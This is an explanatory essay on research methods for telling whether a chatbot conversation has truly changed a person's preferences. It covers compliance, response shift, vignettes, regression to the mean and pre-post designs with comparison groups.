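# Measuring whether a chatbot conversation has really changed what a person prefers

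## Why a different answer may not be a changed mind

Research on how chatbots influence people relies heavily on stated preferences, which are what people say they favour, value or mean in a rating, a ranking or their own words. In the usual study, a researcher asks a question, lets the person talk with a chatbot, and asks the question again. If the second answer differs, the conversation may have changed the person's mind. But people also give different answers out of politeness, because they have guessed what the researcher is after, because they now read the question differently, and sometimes for no reason anyone can find.

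The difference between a new answer and a changed mind matters because researchers already draw large conclusions about AI and human judgement from such studies. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) concluded from an experiment with 53 people at the University of Hong Kong that short conversations can shift core moral values for at least two weeks (*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*). If they are right, products that hundreds of millions of people use every week could change a society's moral standards without anyone noticing. But the study gives no grounds for that fear if the ratings changed for some other reason.

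### An invented study of 24 students

The following study is hypothetical. Twenty-four students at one university each write a definition of the word "fair". Each then talks for 15 minutes with a chatbot, which discusses the definition and proposes a revision. At the end, each student must choose either their own definition or the revision, with no option to call it a tie. The person who designed the chatbot is in the room. Sixteen of the twenty-four choose the revision.

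The sixteen choices directly show only which of two pieces of text a student prefers, though the designer might report that a quarter of an hour with an AI changed how two thirds of the students think about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". An attitude is broader than a preference. It is a fairly lasting evaluation of a person, thing or idea, such as a dislike of grading on a curve. Values are broader still. The psychologist Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes them as desirable goals that motivate action, hold across situations and rank by importance against one another. A student who values fairness above loyalty can switch from one definition to another without changing that ranking. A change at one level also doesn't guarantee a change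 in conduct, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

### Seven explanations for sixteen choices

- The students changed their view. The chatbot gave them a reason they had not considered, and they now think something about fairness that they did not think before.
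- The students complied. Compliance means giving the answer that another party seems to want without holding it privately, and a student might do this to be nice to the chatbot or to avoid turning down the designer's work in front of the designer.
- There was a demand effect, a shift in answers that comes from participants' beliefs about what the researcher hopes to find.
- The students now read the word differently. One wrote about fair shares, the chatbot talked about fair procedures, and she picked the text about procedures because that is what "fair" now brings to mind, while her opinions on shares and procedures stayed where they were.
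- The revision had better wording. A student can hold exactly the view she held at the start and still find that the chatbot put it better.
- Answers fluctuate. People who face the same hard question twice will sometimes answer it differently, even if nothing relevant happened in between.
- It was chance. Another 24 students might have split evenly, and a fair coin in 24 tosses lands heads sixteen or more times in about one run out of thirteen.

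Several of these can be true at once, and different students may have chosen the revision for different reasons.

Better wording could plausibly produce the whole result. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 adults in the UK to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political propositions. An AI model then wrote its own version from the writer's paragraph, from their bullet points, or from only their rating of the proposition on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody tried to persuade the writers of anything. They could edit the AI text until it reflected their opinion, though they did so only 23% of the time, and then they said which version they preferred for explaining that opinion to someone. They preferred the AI's version in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, and the rest were ties.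 If the study had not allowed ties, the AI's share would have been between 63% and 84%, depending on how the writers decided the tied cases. A result of 16 out of 24, or 67%, falls within that range.

The comparison is rough because these models were meant to express the writer's own opinion, while the invented chatbot proposes a change. Still, the same experiment shows that a person's choice of text can be an imprecise guide to their view. Separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs came from an AI, judged the writers' political opinions to be more extreme in the AI versions, by an average of 4.5 points out of 100. The writers disliked the idea of AI making their stance look more extreme, but they mostly chose those versions anyway. About half of those who did said the AI text reflected their opinion better than their own text had.

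People's answers also fluctuate more than most would guess. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, then repeated them six to eight days later. Participants rated whether the agent should do it, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not). With no chatbot or argument in between, 49% of the ratings still changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint.

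People also give inconsistent answers when choosing between two options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual choice around 10–18% of the time. In the larger of the two experiments, they did so 1% of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Misclicks explain little of this, because a pop-up in that experiment asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

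If all 24 students would normally prefer their own definition and 14% of them waver on the day, three or four would choose the revision, well short of the sixteen in the invented result. Fluctuation alone therefore seems a poor explanation, though it could easily account for a few of the sixteen. It causes more trouble in studies that use rating scales, where it can push ratings in a particular direction. Someone who answers 9 out of 9 can only move down, and extreme first answers tend to drift back towards the middle, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues built argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, the same directions in which such ratings tend to drift on their own. The researchers therefore needed to check whether regression to the mean was the cause, and they report that further analyses excluded it.

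### Kelman's three processes

The standard account of compliance comes from the social psychologist Herbert Kelman. He began by distinguishing public conformity from private acceptance, and one of his early experiments shows why the difference matters. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recounts how seventh-grade students received a message about comic books that went against their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Some had strong encouragement and an assured reward for siding with the message, while others had much more freedom. The pressured students agreed with the message most in their essays, but the freer students changed most on questionnaires they filled in before and after. If that carries over to the invented study, the designer's presence could lead more students to choose the revision but fewer to believe in it.

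But two categories did not cover every case. Kelman was struck by accounts of ideological converts and of prisoners who had gone through "thought reform". These people seemed to believe what they said, so they were not merely conforming, but their new beliefs were separate from their other values and depended on outside support. Kelman therefore distinguished three processes in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) and defined them in full in *Processes of Opinion Change* (1961).

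In compliance, a person says what someone else expects, whatever they believe, to get a favourable reaction or avoid an unfavourable one. This is likely when the other party controls something the person needs, as the designer would if they also marked the students' coursework.

In identification, a person adopts an opinion because it belongs to a relationship that is part of their self-image, such as being a doctor's patient or a member of a group. They believe it in private as well as in public, but the belief stays tied to the role. Fifteen minutes seems a short time for this to happen with a chatbot, and people may be more likely to identify with the role of helpful research participant.

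In internalisation, a person adopts an opinion because its content fits values they already hold. The source matters mainly for its credibility. Kelman did not equate internalisation with rationality, since an opinion can fit irrational values.

Compliance, identification and internalisation should lead to different behaviour once no one is watching. A student who complied should return to her own definition when the choice is anonymous and the designer has gone. A student who identified should keep the revision in private, but only while something reminds her of the relationship. A student who internalised it should use the new idea whenever fairness comes up, even when no chatbot is involved, such as in an argument with flatmates about the rent.

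Kelman's 1958 experiment tested this pattern. Black first-year college students heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control things the listeners needed, one seemed attractive, one seemed credible, and the fourth, for comparison, seemed low on all three. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker only brought to mind, and one with neither. Listeners to the powerful speaker showed a change only under surveillance. For the attractive speaker, the change depended on having the speaker in mind. For the credible speaker, it depended on neither surveillance nor having the speaker in mind.

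Identification is the hard case in a chatbot study. If participants fill in an anonymous ballot straight after the conversation, on a page with the chatbot's name at the top, they are no longer being watched but still have their relationship with the chatbot in mind. The ballot would expose compliance, but researchers could still mistake identification for a real change of view. To tell those two apart, they need to ask at another time and in another setting.

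Even a student who has internalised a new view may not express it, because it competes with her other values and with the demands of the moment. People who internalise advice also tend to modify it to suit their own situation. A student who took one idea from the chatbot and rewrote the definition herself would therefore give stronger evidence of internalisation than one who accepted the revision word for word, but the invented study's two-way choice could not record her response. Kelman also warned that the processes rarely occur in pure form, so we should not expect each of the sixteen students to fit neatly into one of them.

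### Terms for comparing groups

Testing most of the seven explanations requires a comparison group, a second set of students who go through everything except the part of the conversation being tested. In the invented study, they might write a definition, chat for 15 minutes about campus food, receive a revision that nobody has argued for, and then make the same choice with the same designer in the room. If just as many of them chose the revision, the argument probably had little effect.

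This works only with random assignment, which means putting people into groups by chance, such as with a computer's coin toss. If students picked their own group, the ones who like chatbots might all end up in one of them. With random assignment, only chance determines how enthusiasts and sceptics are spread across the two groups, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

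A percentage point is the unit for the gap between two percentages. If 60% of one group and 45% of the other choose the revision, the gap is 15 percentage points. A paper could also say that the first group chose it "a third more often", which sounds bigger, so it is worth checking which figure a paper reports.

For ratings, researchers often use standard deviation (SD) units. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and an effect in SD units is the size of the effect divided by that spread:

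effect in SD units = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ SD

If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation (SD) of 20, a difference of 5 points is 0.25 SD. Dividing by the SD lets readers compare studies that used different scales.

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how much chance could have moved it. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval in the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions behind the calculation held. An estimate of 15 percentage points with an interval from 1 to 29 is compatible with both almost no effect and a very large one. People often misread these intervals, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains the mistakes. The interval accounts only for chance.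 With 2,400 students instead of 24 it would be far narrower, but if the students were being polite, the study would still be measuring politeness rather than a change in what they prefer.

Each explanation therefore needs its own kind of test:

| Explanation | Test that can exclude it |
|---|---|
| Changed view | A private follow-up some time later, on new cases; if the group that had the conversation answers like the comparison group, a lasting change is unlikely |
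| Compliance with the chatbot or the designer | An anonymous choice with the designer absent and the chatbot out of sight |
| Demand effect | Varying what participants believe the researcher hopes to find, and seeing whether their answers follow |
| New reading of the word | Asking what the word means to each person, and having them judge the same concrete cases before and after |
| Better wording | A comparison group that chooses between its own text and an equally polished rewrite with the same meaning |
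| Ordinary fluctuation | A comparison group that answers the same question twice with no conversation about it in between |
| Chance | Random assignment of enough people that the confidence interval for the difference between groups excludes zero |

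## Deciding which kind of change is being claimed

Before writing any questions, a researcher has to decide what the conversation might have changed, because a paper could report several kinds of change as a changed preference. One of the 24 students, for example, may have changed her verdict on a single case, such as whether a lottery is a fair way to give out rooms in a new hall of residence. She may have changed her attitude to a whole issue, such as how the university treats poorer students. She may now rank equality above loyalty, or she may define "fair" differently.

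Each claim needs its own measure. For a verdict, the researcher can describe the same case twice and ask for a judgement each time. Measuring an attitude takes several questions, because answers to a single question are noisy. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* estimated that random error accounts for 23% of the variation in answers to questions about political issues. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, reduced such error by averaging answers to many questions on the same broad area.

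To measure a change in how a person ranks values, a researcher needs a task in which raising one value means lowering another. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) describes one from health research, in which patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points among them. The drawback of a fixed total is that a student who takes ten points away from loyalty has to give them to something else, even if she thinks no better of it than before. To measure a change in how a person defines a word, the researcher can ask what the word means and then ask about cases that fit only one of the old and new definitions.

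### Alpha, beta and gamma change

A single rating can rise for different reasons. In 1976 the organisational researchers Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager sorted these reasons into three types. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines them as follows.

In gamma change, people redefine the concept they are rating. Workers who rate "peer leadership" before and after a training course may mean something different by it the second time. In beta change, the concept stays the same but people recalibrate the scale, so that behaviour they once rated 2 now gets a 3. Once the researcher has ruled out both, the remaining change is alpha change, which Bedeian and colleagues also call real change.

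They add that gamma change makes before-and-after comparisons almost meaningless unless the programme was meant to produce it. A chatbot that proposes new definitions is meant to produce it, so this shift in meaning is the main result in a study of definitions, though it would be an error in a study of verdicts.

### A rating that goes from 4 to 6

Suppose the student rates the fairness of the room lottery from 0 to 10, giving it 4 before the conversation and 6 after. For simplicity, assume her rating is the average of two judgements: how well the lottery gets rooms to the students who need them, and how even-handed the procedure is. Before the conversation, she gives the first a 2 and the second a 6.

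In a case of alpha change, the chatbot might tell her that students in serious need get rooms before the lottery starts. Her judgement on need then rises to 6, which brings the average of her two judgements to 6.

Or the chatbot might describe colleges that auction their rooms. With those in mind, she uses higher numbers for everything, so her 2 becomes a 4 and her 6 becomes an 8. This shift in how she uses the scale, called beta change, brings the average to 6 again, though she thinks no better of the lottery than she did.

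Or the chatbot might persuade her that fairness is only about procedure. She then drops need from the average and is left with 6, which is gamma change.

The table adds a fixed case that the conversation never mentions, in which an official privately picks the poorest applicants. At the start, the user rates this case 8 for need and 2 for procedure, so 5 overall.

| Question | Before | After alpha change | After beta change | After gamma change |
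|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fair is the lottery? | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| How well do the rooms go to those who need them? | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| How even-handed is the procedure? | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| How fair is it for an official to pick the poorest applicants in private? | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

A researcher who asks only the first question cannot tell the three apart. The four answers together form a different pattern in each case, although real answers would be noisier than these and a student could change in more than one way at once.

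Bedeian and colleagues proposed a different check, which is to ask people at both times how things are and how they would like them to be. On their definitions the ideal ratings cannot show alpha change, so a shift in them points to beta or gamma change. For each person the researcher fits a line through the ideal ratings on many questions:

later ideal = a + b × earlier ideal

If a is 0 and b is 1, the person is using the scale as before. In the beta column above, a would be 2 and b would be 1. The student's first rating of 4 becomes 2 + 4 = 6 on her new scale, so her real change is 6 − 6 = 0. The method works poorly for fairness because most people want policies to be completely fair and would give an ideal of 10 both times. Fixed cases like the official's private choice avoid that problem.

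### Response shift

Health researchers had the same problem when patients with life-threatening illnesses reported a stable or even improving quality of life. They call it response shift, a change in a person's answers that occurs because the person now uses the scale, or understands the word, differently. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, traced it to changes in people's internal standards, their values and their idea of what quality of life is.

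*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of three kinds of change. In recalibration, or beta change, a man who rated his back pain at 5 out of 10 rates the same pain at 3 after an attack of renal colic teaches him what terrible pain is like. In reprioritisation, relationships may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical abilities do after a car crash. In reconceptualisation, or gamma change, a person who has been through depression may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

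Reprioritisation is the only kind of change with no counterpart in the 1976 scheme. If the student still cared about both need and procedure but gave procedure three quarters of the weight, her rating of the lottery would be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. That extra point might mislead a researcher studying one policy, but it is the effect a researcher studying value rankings hopes to detect.

Vanier and colleagues define response shift more narrowly, as a change in score that the change in the target does not fully explain. If anything else about the person helps predict the change in score after accounting for the change in the target, there may be response shift. Applying this definition requires naming the target first, so the claim that "the preference changed" is too vague to test.

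They also distinguish response shift from compliance and demand effects. A participant who gives the answer the researcher wants may understand the question just as she did before. Sébille and colleagues warn that a mismatch between score and target is not enough to establish response shift. If patients report less acute pain but the same pain overall, they may have got used to it, or they may have taken a painkiller that works only on acute pain.

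### Asking people to re-rate the past

The best-known test for recalibration came from a puzzling result in education research. As Vanier and colleagues recount, Howard and colleagues reported in 1979 on a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard's team suspected that they had changed their standard for what counts as dogmatic, and proposed the then-test. After answering the second questionnaire, people rate their earlier state again, from where they stand now. This gives three quantities:

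conventional change = after − before

then-test change = after − then-test

recalibration = before − then-test

If the student's view of the lottery really moved, she should give her earlier view a 4, and the then-test change is 2. If only her scale moved, she should give it a 6, and the then-test change is 0. But the then-test does not separate a new scale from a new meaning, because she might also say 6 if she has redefined "fair" and her old view of the procedure was already a 6 under the new definition.

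A retrospective rating also depends on memory. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, studied 101 older hospital patients in Brisbane, who rated their health from 0 to 100. Their average rating rose from 63.2 soon after admission to 72.5 at discharge, an improvement of 9.3. At discharge, they also looked back and rated their health on admission at only 45.7 on average, which makes the improvement nearly 27. When McPhail and Haines asked them to recall their original ratings, the average answer was 47.5, almost 16 points lower than the ratings they had actually given.

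The two researchers corrected the then-test change for this error and got 11.0, close to the conventional 9.3. They concluded that recall bias explained much of the disagreement. But the agreement after correction is partly built into the formula, which simplifies to:

corrected change = conventional change + (recalled answer − then-test)

The patients gave almost the same number for their recalled answer and for the then-test, so the corrected figure was bound to be close to the conventional one. Perhaps they could not separate how they had been from what they had answered. Vanier and colleagues also mention that cause and effect could be reversed, with people unable to recall their old ratings because they now use the scale differently.

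Memory is probably a bigger problem for opinions than for health. A patient can think back to whether she could climb the stairs, but a student asked to re-rate her earlier view of a lottery has little to go on except what she remembers thinking. Psychologists have found that people sometimes infer their past state from their present one and a belief about whether they should have changed. A participant who thinks a good discussion changes minds may therefore infer that her old view was further from her present one, and the then-test would record a change she never went through.

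### Anchoring vignettes

The official who picks poor applicants in private is an example of an anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person or case that people rate on the same scale as the thing under study. If someone's rating of the same description changes, their use of the scale or their understanding of the concept may have changed.

Researchers can also replace the numbers with positions relative to vignettes. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* explains the usual method, in which three vignettes run from low to high. A person's own rating can match one of the vignettes, fall between two neighboring ones, or lie below or above all three, which makes seven possible positions. If the student adds 2 to every rating, the lottery keeps its place among the vignettes. If she thinks better of the lottery alone, it moves above some of them. The method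 becomes difficult to apply when people rate two vignettes the same or put them in an unexpected order. In a fairness study, an unexpected order could be useful as a sign that someone has redefined the word.

Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, set out two assumptions behind the method. People must judge the vignettes by the same standards as they judge themselves, and different people must understand each description in the same way. For comparisons within one person, the second assumption becomes that she understands each description the same way both times.

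Topp and colleagues asked 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate 16 vignettes describing invented patients, and 93 of them did so again three to six months later. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means almost none, the agreement between a person's two ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.55. The average rating did not shift significantly for 13 of the 16 vignettes, so most of the changes had no common direction. The researchers doubt that vignettes suit the study of response shift, at least for these patients and this questionnaire. In *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, by contrast, people's ratings of the same vignettes differed only slightly over time. It is probably safest to use several vignettes and compare group averages, without reading much into a two-point change in one person's rating.

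In fairness studies, a researcher could also mistake a real change of view for a recalibrated scale, because a student who thinks differently about fairness should rate other cases differently too. The vignettes should therefore include some cases that the chatbot's argument bears on and some that it does not. For example, an argument about need and procedure in housing gives a student no reason to reconsider a referee who takes a bribe. If her rating of the referee rises along with all the others, she is probably using the scale differently. If only her ratings of the relevant cases change, she has probably applied the argument.

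### Whether there was a preference to change

All these tests assume that the student had some view of fairness before anyone asked her, but she may not have. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers, later called non-attitudes, have no real opinion behind them. He had data from Americans who answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

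The question with the least stable answers asked about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. Those answers fitted a stark model almost perfectly, in which some people have a fixed view and everyone else answers at random. If a share s of people have a fixed view, and the others take either side equally often, then:

share giving the same answer twice = s + (1 − s) ÷ 2

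Applied to the typical question, where the share was 65%, the model would mean that only 30% of people had a fixed view.

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue instead that much of the instability is measurement error in individual questions, which averaging several questions reduces. Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) tracked immigration attitudes in nine data sets that followed the same people over time, and found them remarkably stable even through economic and political shocks. Converse himself found much steadier answers among people who had brought up an issue unprompted. It seems that some people have settled views on some issues, and that a researcher should find out which participants do before claiming to have changed their views.

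Psychologists raised a different doubt, which applies even to people who think carefully. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often build a preference in the course of answering. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players could choose between two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
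- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the players who chose the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second. In Slovic's explanation, people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards too little, whereas people choosing pay more attention to the odds. Economists who set out to discredit the finding kept reproducing it, and it disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

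The same thing happened in a problem about road safety, where 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

The invented study asks students to write a definition at the start and to choose between two at the end. The switch from writing to choosing could by itself change their answers. A researcher should ask the question in the same form both times, or show that the change appears with more than one form of the question.

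A sceptic can go further and argue that if people build their preferences when asked, each of the two answers was a product of the question that prompted it, so there was no earlier preference for the chatbot to change.

For some participants this is right, and it is more accurate to say that the conversation helped them form a view. But a newly formed preference can still last. Whether or not the student had a view of fairness at two o'clock, a researcher can test whether the view she had at three lasts a fortnight, whether she applies it to cases the chatbot never mentioned, and whether she stands by it on reflection. A student who made up her answer on the spot would have no particular reason to pass all three tests. Asking the question twice before the conversation would also give a rough idea of who already had a steady view, though a participant who guesses between two options will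 repeat her first answer half the time.

### Criteria for a genuine change

For a study of chatbot conversations, a workable definition of genuine change is a difference in answers that meets these conditions:

- People assigned to the conversation differ from a comparison group, so the conversation caused the difference.
- They give the new answer in private, away from the chatbot and the researcher.
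- The change appears in more than one form of question, for example in both ratings and choices.
- Ratings of fixed cases that the argument does not bear on stay where they were.
- The difference is still there at a later measurement.
- It carries over to new cases where the old and new views imply different answers.
- When people later see both of their answers side by side, they endorse the new one for reasons that concern the subject.

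The last condition needs care because people sometimes defend a choice they never made (choice blindness). Health research offers a partial model for handling this condition. In *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026) describe interviews in which knee-surgery patients tried to recall their scores from before the operation and then saw the real ones. The patients did not treat the old scores as the truth, and explained how their frame of reference had changed since then. They may still have misremembered. The equivalent in a chatbot study would be a student who looks at her old definition and can say what she now thinks it is missing.

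A modest claim has to meet fewer of these conditions. A paper that claims only that students changed their verdict on one lottery for an afternoon does not need to show persistence or carry-over, but one that claims they changed their values needs to show both.

A student's definition can meet most of the conditions while her verdicts stay the same. Suppose she used to define fairness as giving people what they need and now defines it as an even-handed procedure. The comparison group may show no such change. She may write the new definition in private, pick it over the old one when offered both, repeat it a month later and defend it well. Her verdicts on the fixed cases will be unchanged, like all her others. But the change will not carry over to cases where the two definitions imply different verdicts. If she still rates the official's private choice at 5, when a purely procedural definition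 implies a 2, she has changed how she explains the word "fair" without changing how she judges what is fair. A study that tests only cases where both definitions imply the same verdict would miss this, because her verdicts would stay the same whether or not she had started to use the new definition.

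## Asking before and after, with a comparison group

To show that a conversation caused a difference in answers, researchers usually combine a comparison group with a pre-post design, in which they ask the same outcome question before and after the conversation. There are five steps:

1. Word the question and its scale, and keep both for the whole study.
2. Ask everyone the question, then assign people to groups at random.
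3. Hold the conversation with one group while the comparison group does something else.
4. Ask everyone the same question again.
5. Work out the average change in each group and subtract the comparison group's change.

Suppose a few hundred students rate the fairness of the room lottery from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The average rises from 50 to 60 among those who discuss the lottery with the chatbot, and from 50 to 53 in a comparison group who chat about campus food. The comparison group rose 3 points without any argument about lotteries, so the estimated effect of discussing the lottery is 7 points.

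The order within step 2 matters because first answers are a baseline only if people give them before learning what is coming. In an experiment on immigration attitudes, Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had to tell one group in advance that they would be chatting live with another person, because the recruitment platform required it. In their first answers, people in this group already differed from the other groups in their feelings towards people who disagreed with them, but not in their opinions on immigration.

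### Keeping the question the same

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) violated Step 1. The researchers recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site to talk with a chatbot that argued for healthier eating. In three of the four groups, a second AI agent joined the chat as another target of persuasion, and either gave in partway through or held out to the end. The researchers wanted to know whether people would follow its example.

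In one study, researchers asked people before the chat how often they usually ate three meals a day. Afterwards, they asked how often people would like to. Both answers were on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the difference as attitude change. But someone who skips breakfast most days and has long wished she didn't could go from 2 to 5 even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

Two other decisions probably made the changes look bigger. The researchers chose each person's topic from the habits the person rated 3 or lower, and low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. If both topics qualified, they used the one whose rating had changed more.

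The comparisons between groups are more reliable, because all four groups answered the same two questions. Among people who had first made small talk with the second agent, ratings rose by 0.625 points more if it gave in than if it held out. This difference is evidence about the second agent's influence, but it doesn't show how much effect the persuasion itself had, because even the group Sasaki and Inaba call the control talked with the persuading chatbot.

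### What the subtraction removes

Statisticians call the calculation in step 5 difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before in the conversation group) − (after − before in the comparison group)

It works because much of what moves a second answer has nothing to do with the conversation. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, list the main causes. Something may happen in the world between the two questions. People get tired or bored. Answering once can change how they answer the next time, and the measuring instrument can itself change. With random assignment, all of these should affect both groups about equally:

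change in the conversation group = effect of the conversation + everything else

change in the comparison group = everything else

Another of Walter's experiments measured Americans' support for Ukraine before and after a chatbot conversation. One group talked with a chatbot that tried to move them towards a moderate position, and the other with a chatbot that did not. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative fell from 1.86 to 1.58 in the first group and rose from 1.80 to 1.84 in the second. The difference-in-differences is −0.28 − 0.04 = −0.32, and the 95% confidence interval for the size of this reduction is about 0.08 to 0.55.

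The subtraction fails when "everything else" is not the same in both groups. In a chatbot study, the most likely reason is dropout. If the students who find the chatbot annoying close the window, those who remain will be the ones who liked its argument, and the average will rise even if nobody changed their mind. A researcher should report how many people left each group and ask everyone the final question, including those who abandoned the chat.

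### Regression to the mean

How far extreme first answers drift back towards the average depends on the retest correlation, which measures how closely people's second answers follow their first ones when nothing has happened in between. A correlation of 1 means that the first answer predicts the second perfectly, and 0 means that it is no help at all. If the average and the spread of answers stay the same, then:

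predicted second answer = average + correlation × (first answer − average)

If the average is 50 and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.7, a student who first answers 80 is expected to answer 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 71 the second time. She appears to have moved nine points, though nobody tried to influence her. A student who first answers 20 is expected to answer 29. An answer of 80 usually reflects both settled opinion and chance influences, such as a good mood or a generous reading of the question, which are unlikely to recur.

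In a full sample these movements cancel out, because as many people drift down as up. They become a problem when a researcher selects people with strong views or measures how far people are from the middle. Walter reasonably did both, because he was studying depolarisation and people already in the middle cannot become less polarised.

In the Ukraine experiment, 811 people rated what the next US administration should do, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). The experiment left out anyone who initially chose option 4, which was to keep support at its current level. The rest chatted for up to six minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the treatment group, the chatbot was instructed to bring people to option 4, and 32.8% of that group moved closer to it.

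About a third of the people who talked with the persuasive chatbot moved closer to option 4, but so did 9.1% of the control group, whose chatbot was not trying to move them there. The difference is 23.7 percentage points. In scale points, the persuasive chatbot brought people 0.39 closer to the middle than the control chatbot did. Ordinary drift and persuasion push answers in the same direction here, so a researcher without a control group could not have separated them and might have reported that the chatbot made a third of its users more moderate.

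The immigration experiment had no such comparison group. Participants talked with a chatbot, talked with a person who had a cash incentive to persuade them, or read a text. All three treatments aimed to move them to the middle of the scale. The average distance from the middle fell in all three groups, although the fall among those who talked with a person could easily be due to chance. Walter concludes that all three treatments reduced polarisation, but some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because he again left out everyone who started in the middle.

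The human persuaders' own answers add to that suspicion, because they also moved towards the middle, from an average distance of 1.87 to 1.75. This shift did not differ significantly from that of the people they were persuading. The persuaders had seen the same arguments, so they may have persuaded themselves, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

### Adjusting for the first answer

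Random assignment makes groups equal only on average, so one group often starts a little ahead. Suppose the conversation group goes from 54 to 61 and the comparison group from 50 to 51. The final answers differ by 10 points, while difference-in-differences gives 7 − 1 = 6.

The conversation group started four points ahead by chance. With a retest correlation of 0.7, that lead should have shrunk to 2.8 points on its own, so the best estimate of the conversation's effect is 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 points. Ignoring the lead overestimates the effect, and subtracting all four points underestimates it.

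All three calculations have the same form:

effect = gap after − b × gap before

Here b is 0 for a comparison of final answers alone and 1 for difference-in-differences. Analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, estimates b from the data by fitting this equation to everyone's answers:

second answer = a + b × first answer + effect × group

The group variable is 1 for people who had the conversation and 0 for the others. If answers are equally spread out at both times, b is close to the retest correlation.

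The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise. Variance is a measure of how much an estimate would bounce around if the researcher repeated the study, and the number of participants needed is proportional to it. Writing r for the correlation between first and second answers within each group, the variance compared with using final answers alone is:

1 + b² − 2br

This is 1 when b is 0 and 2 − 2r when b is 1. It is smallest when b equals r, where it is 1 − r².

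To turn this into a sample size, a researcher must choose the study's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power, the usual significance test and two equal groups, a study that compares only final answers needs this many people in total:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD units)²

For an effect of 0.2 SD, that is 4 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 784. The other columns of the table show 784 multiplied by the variances above.

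| Correlation between the two answers | Final answers only | Difference-in-differences | Adjusting for the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 784 | 1,098 | 713 |
| 0.5 | 784 | 784 | 588 |
| 0.7 | 784 | 470 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 784 | 314 | 282 |

If the answers before and after the conversation have a correlation of 0.8, asking the extra question adds about as much statistical power as recruiting 500 more participants. Brauer (2018) notes that in some pre-post designs, adjusting for the first answer gives more power than treating the two answers as repeated measurements.

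When the correlation between the first and second answers is below 0.5, subtracting the first from the second gives a noisier estimate than using the second alone. This is another reason to ask the same question both times. What people eat may only weakly predict what they would like to eat, in which case asking about one before the conversation and the other after, then subtracting, mostly adds noise.

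### Whether asking first distorts the result

Many researchers still avoid asking first because they worry that it changes how people respond to the conversation. A student who has just given the lottery 40 may feel she ought to stick to it, and this consistency pressure would make the chatbot look less persuasive than it is. The first question could also start her thinking about fairness, or reveal the purpose of the study, which could produce a demand effect.

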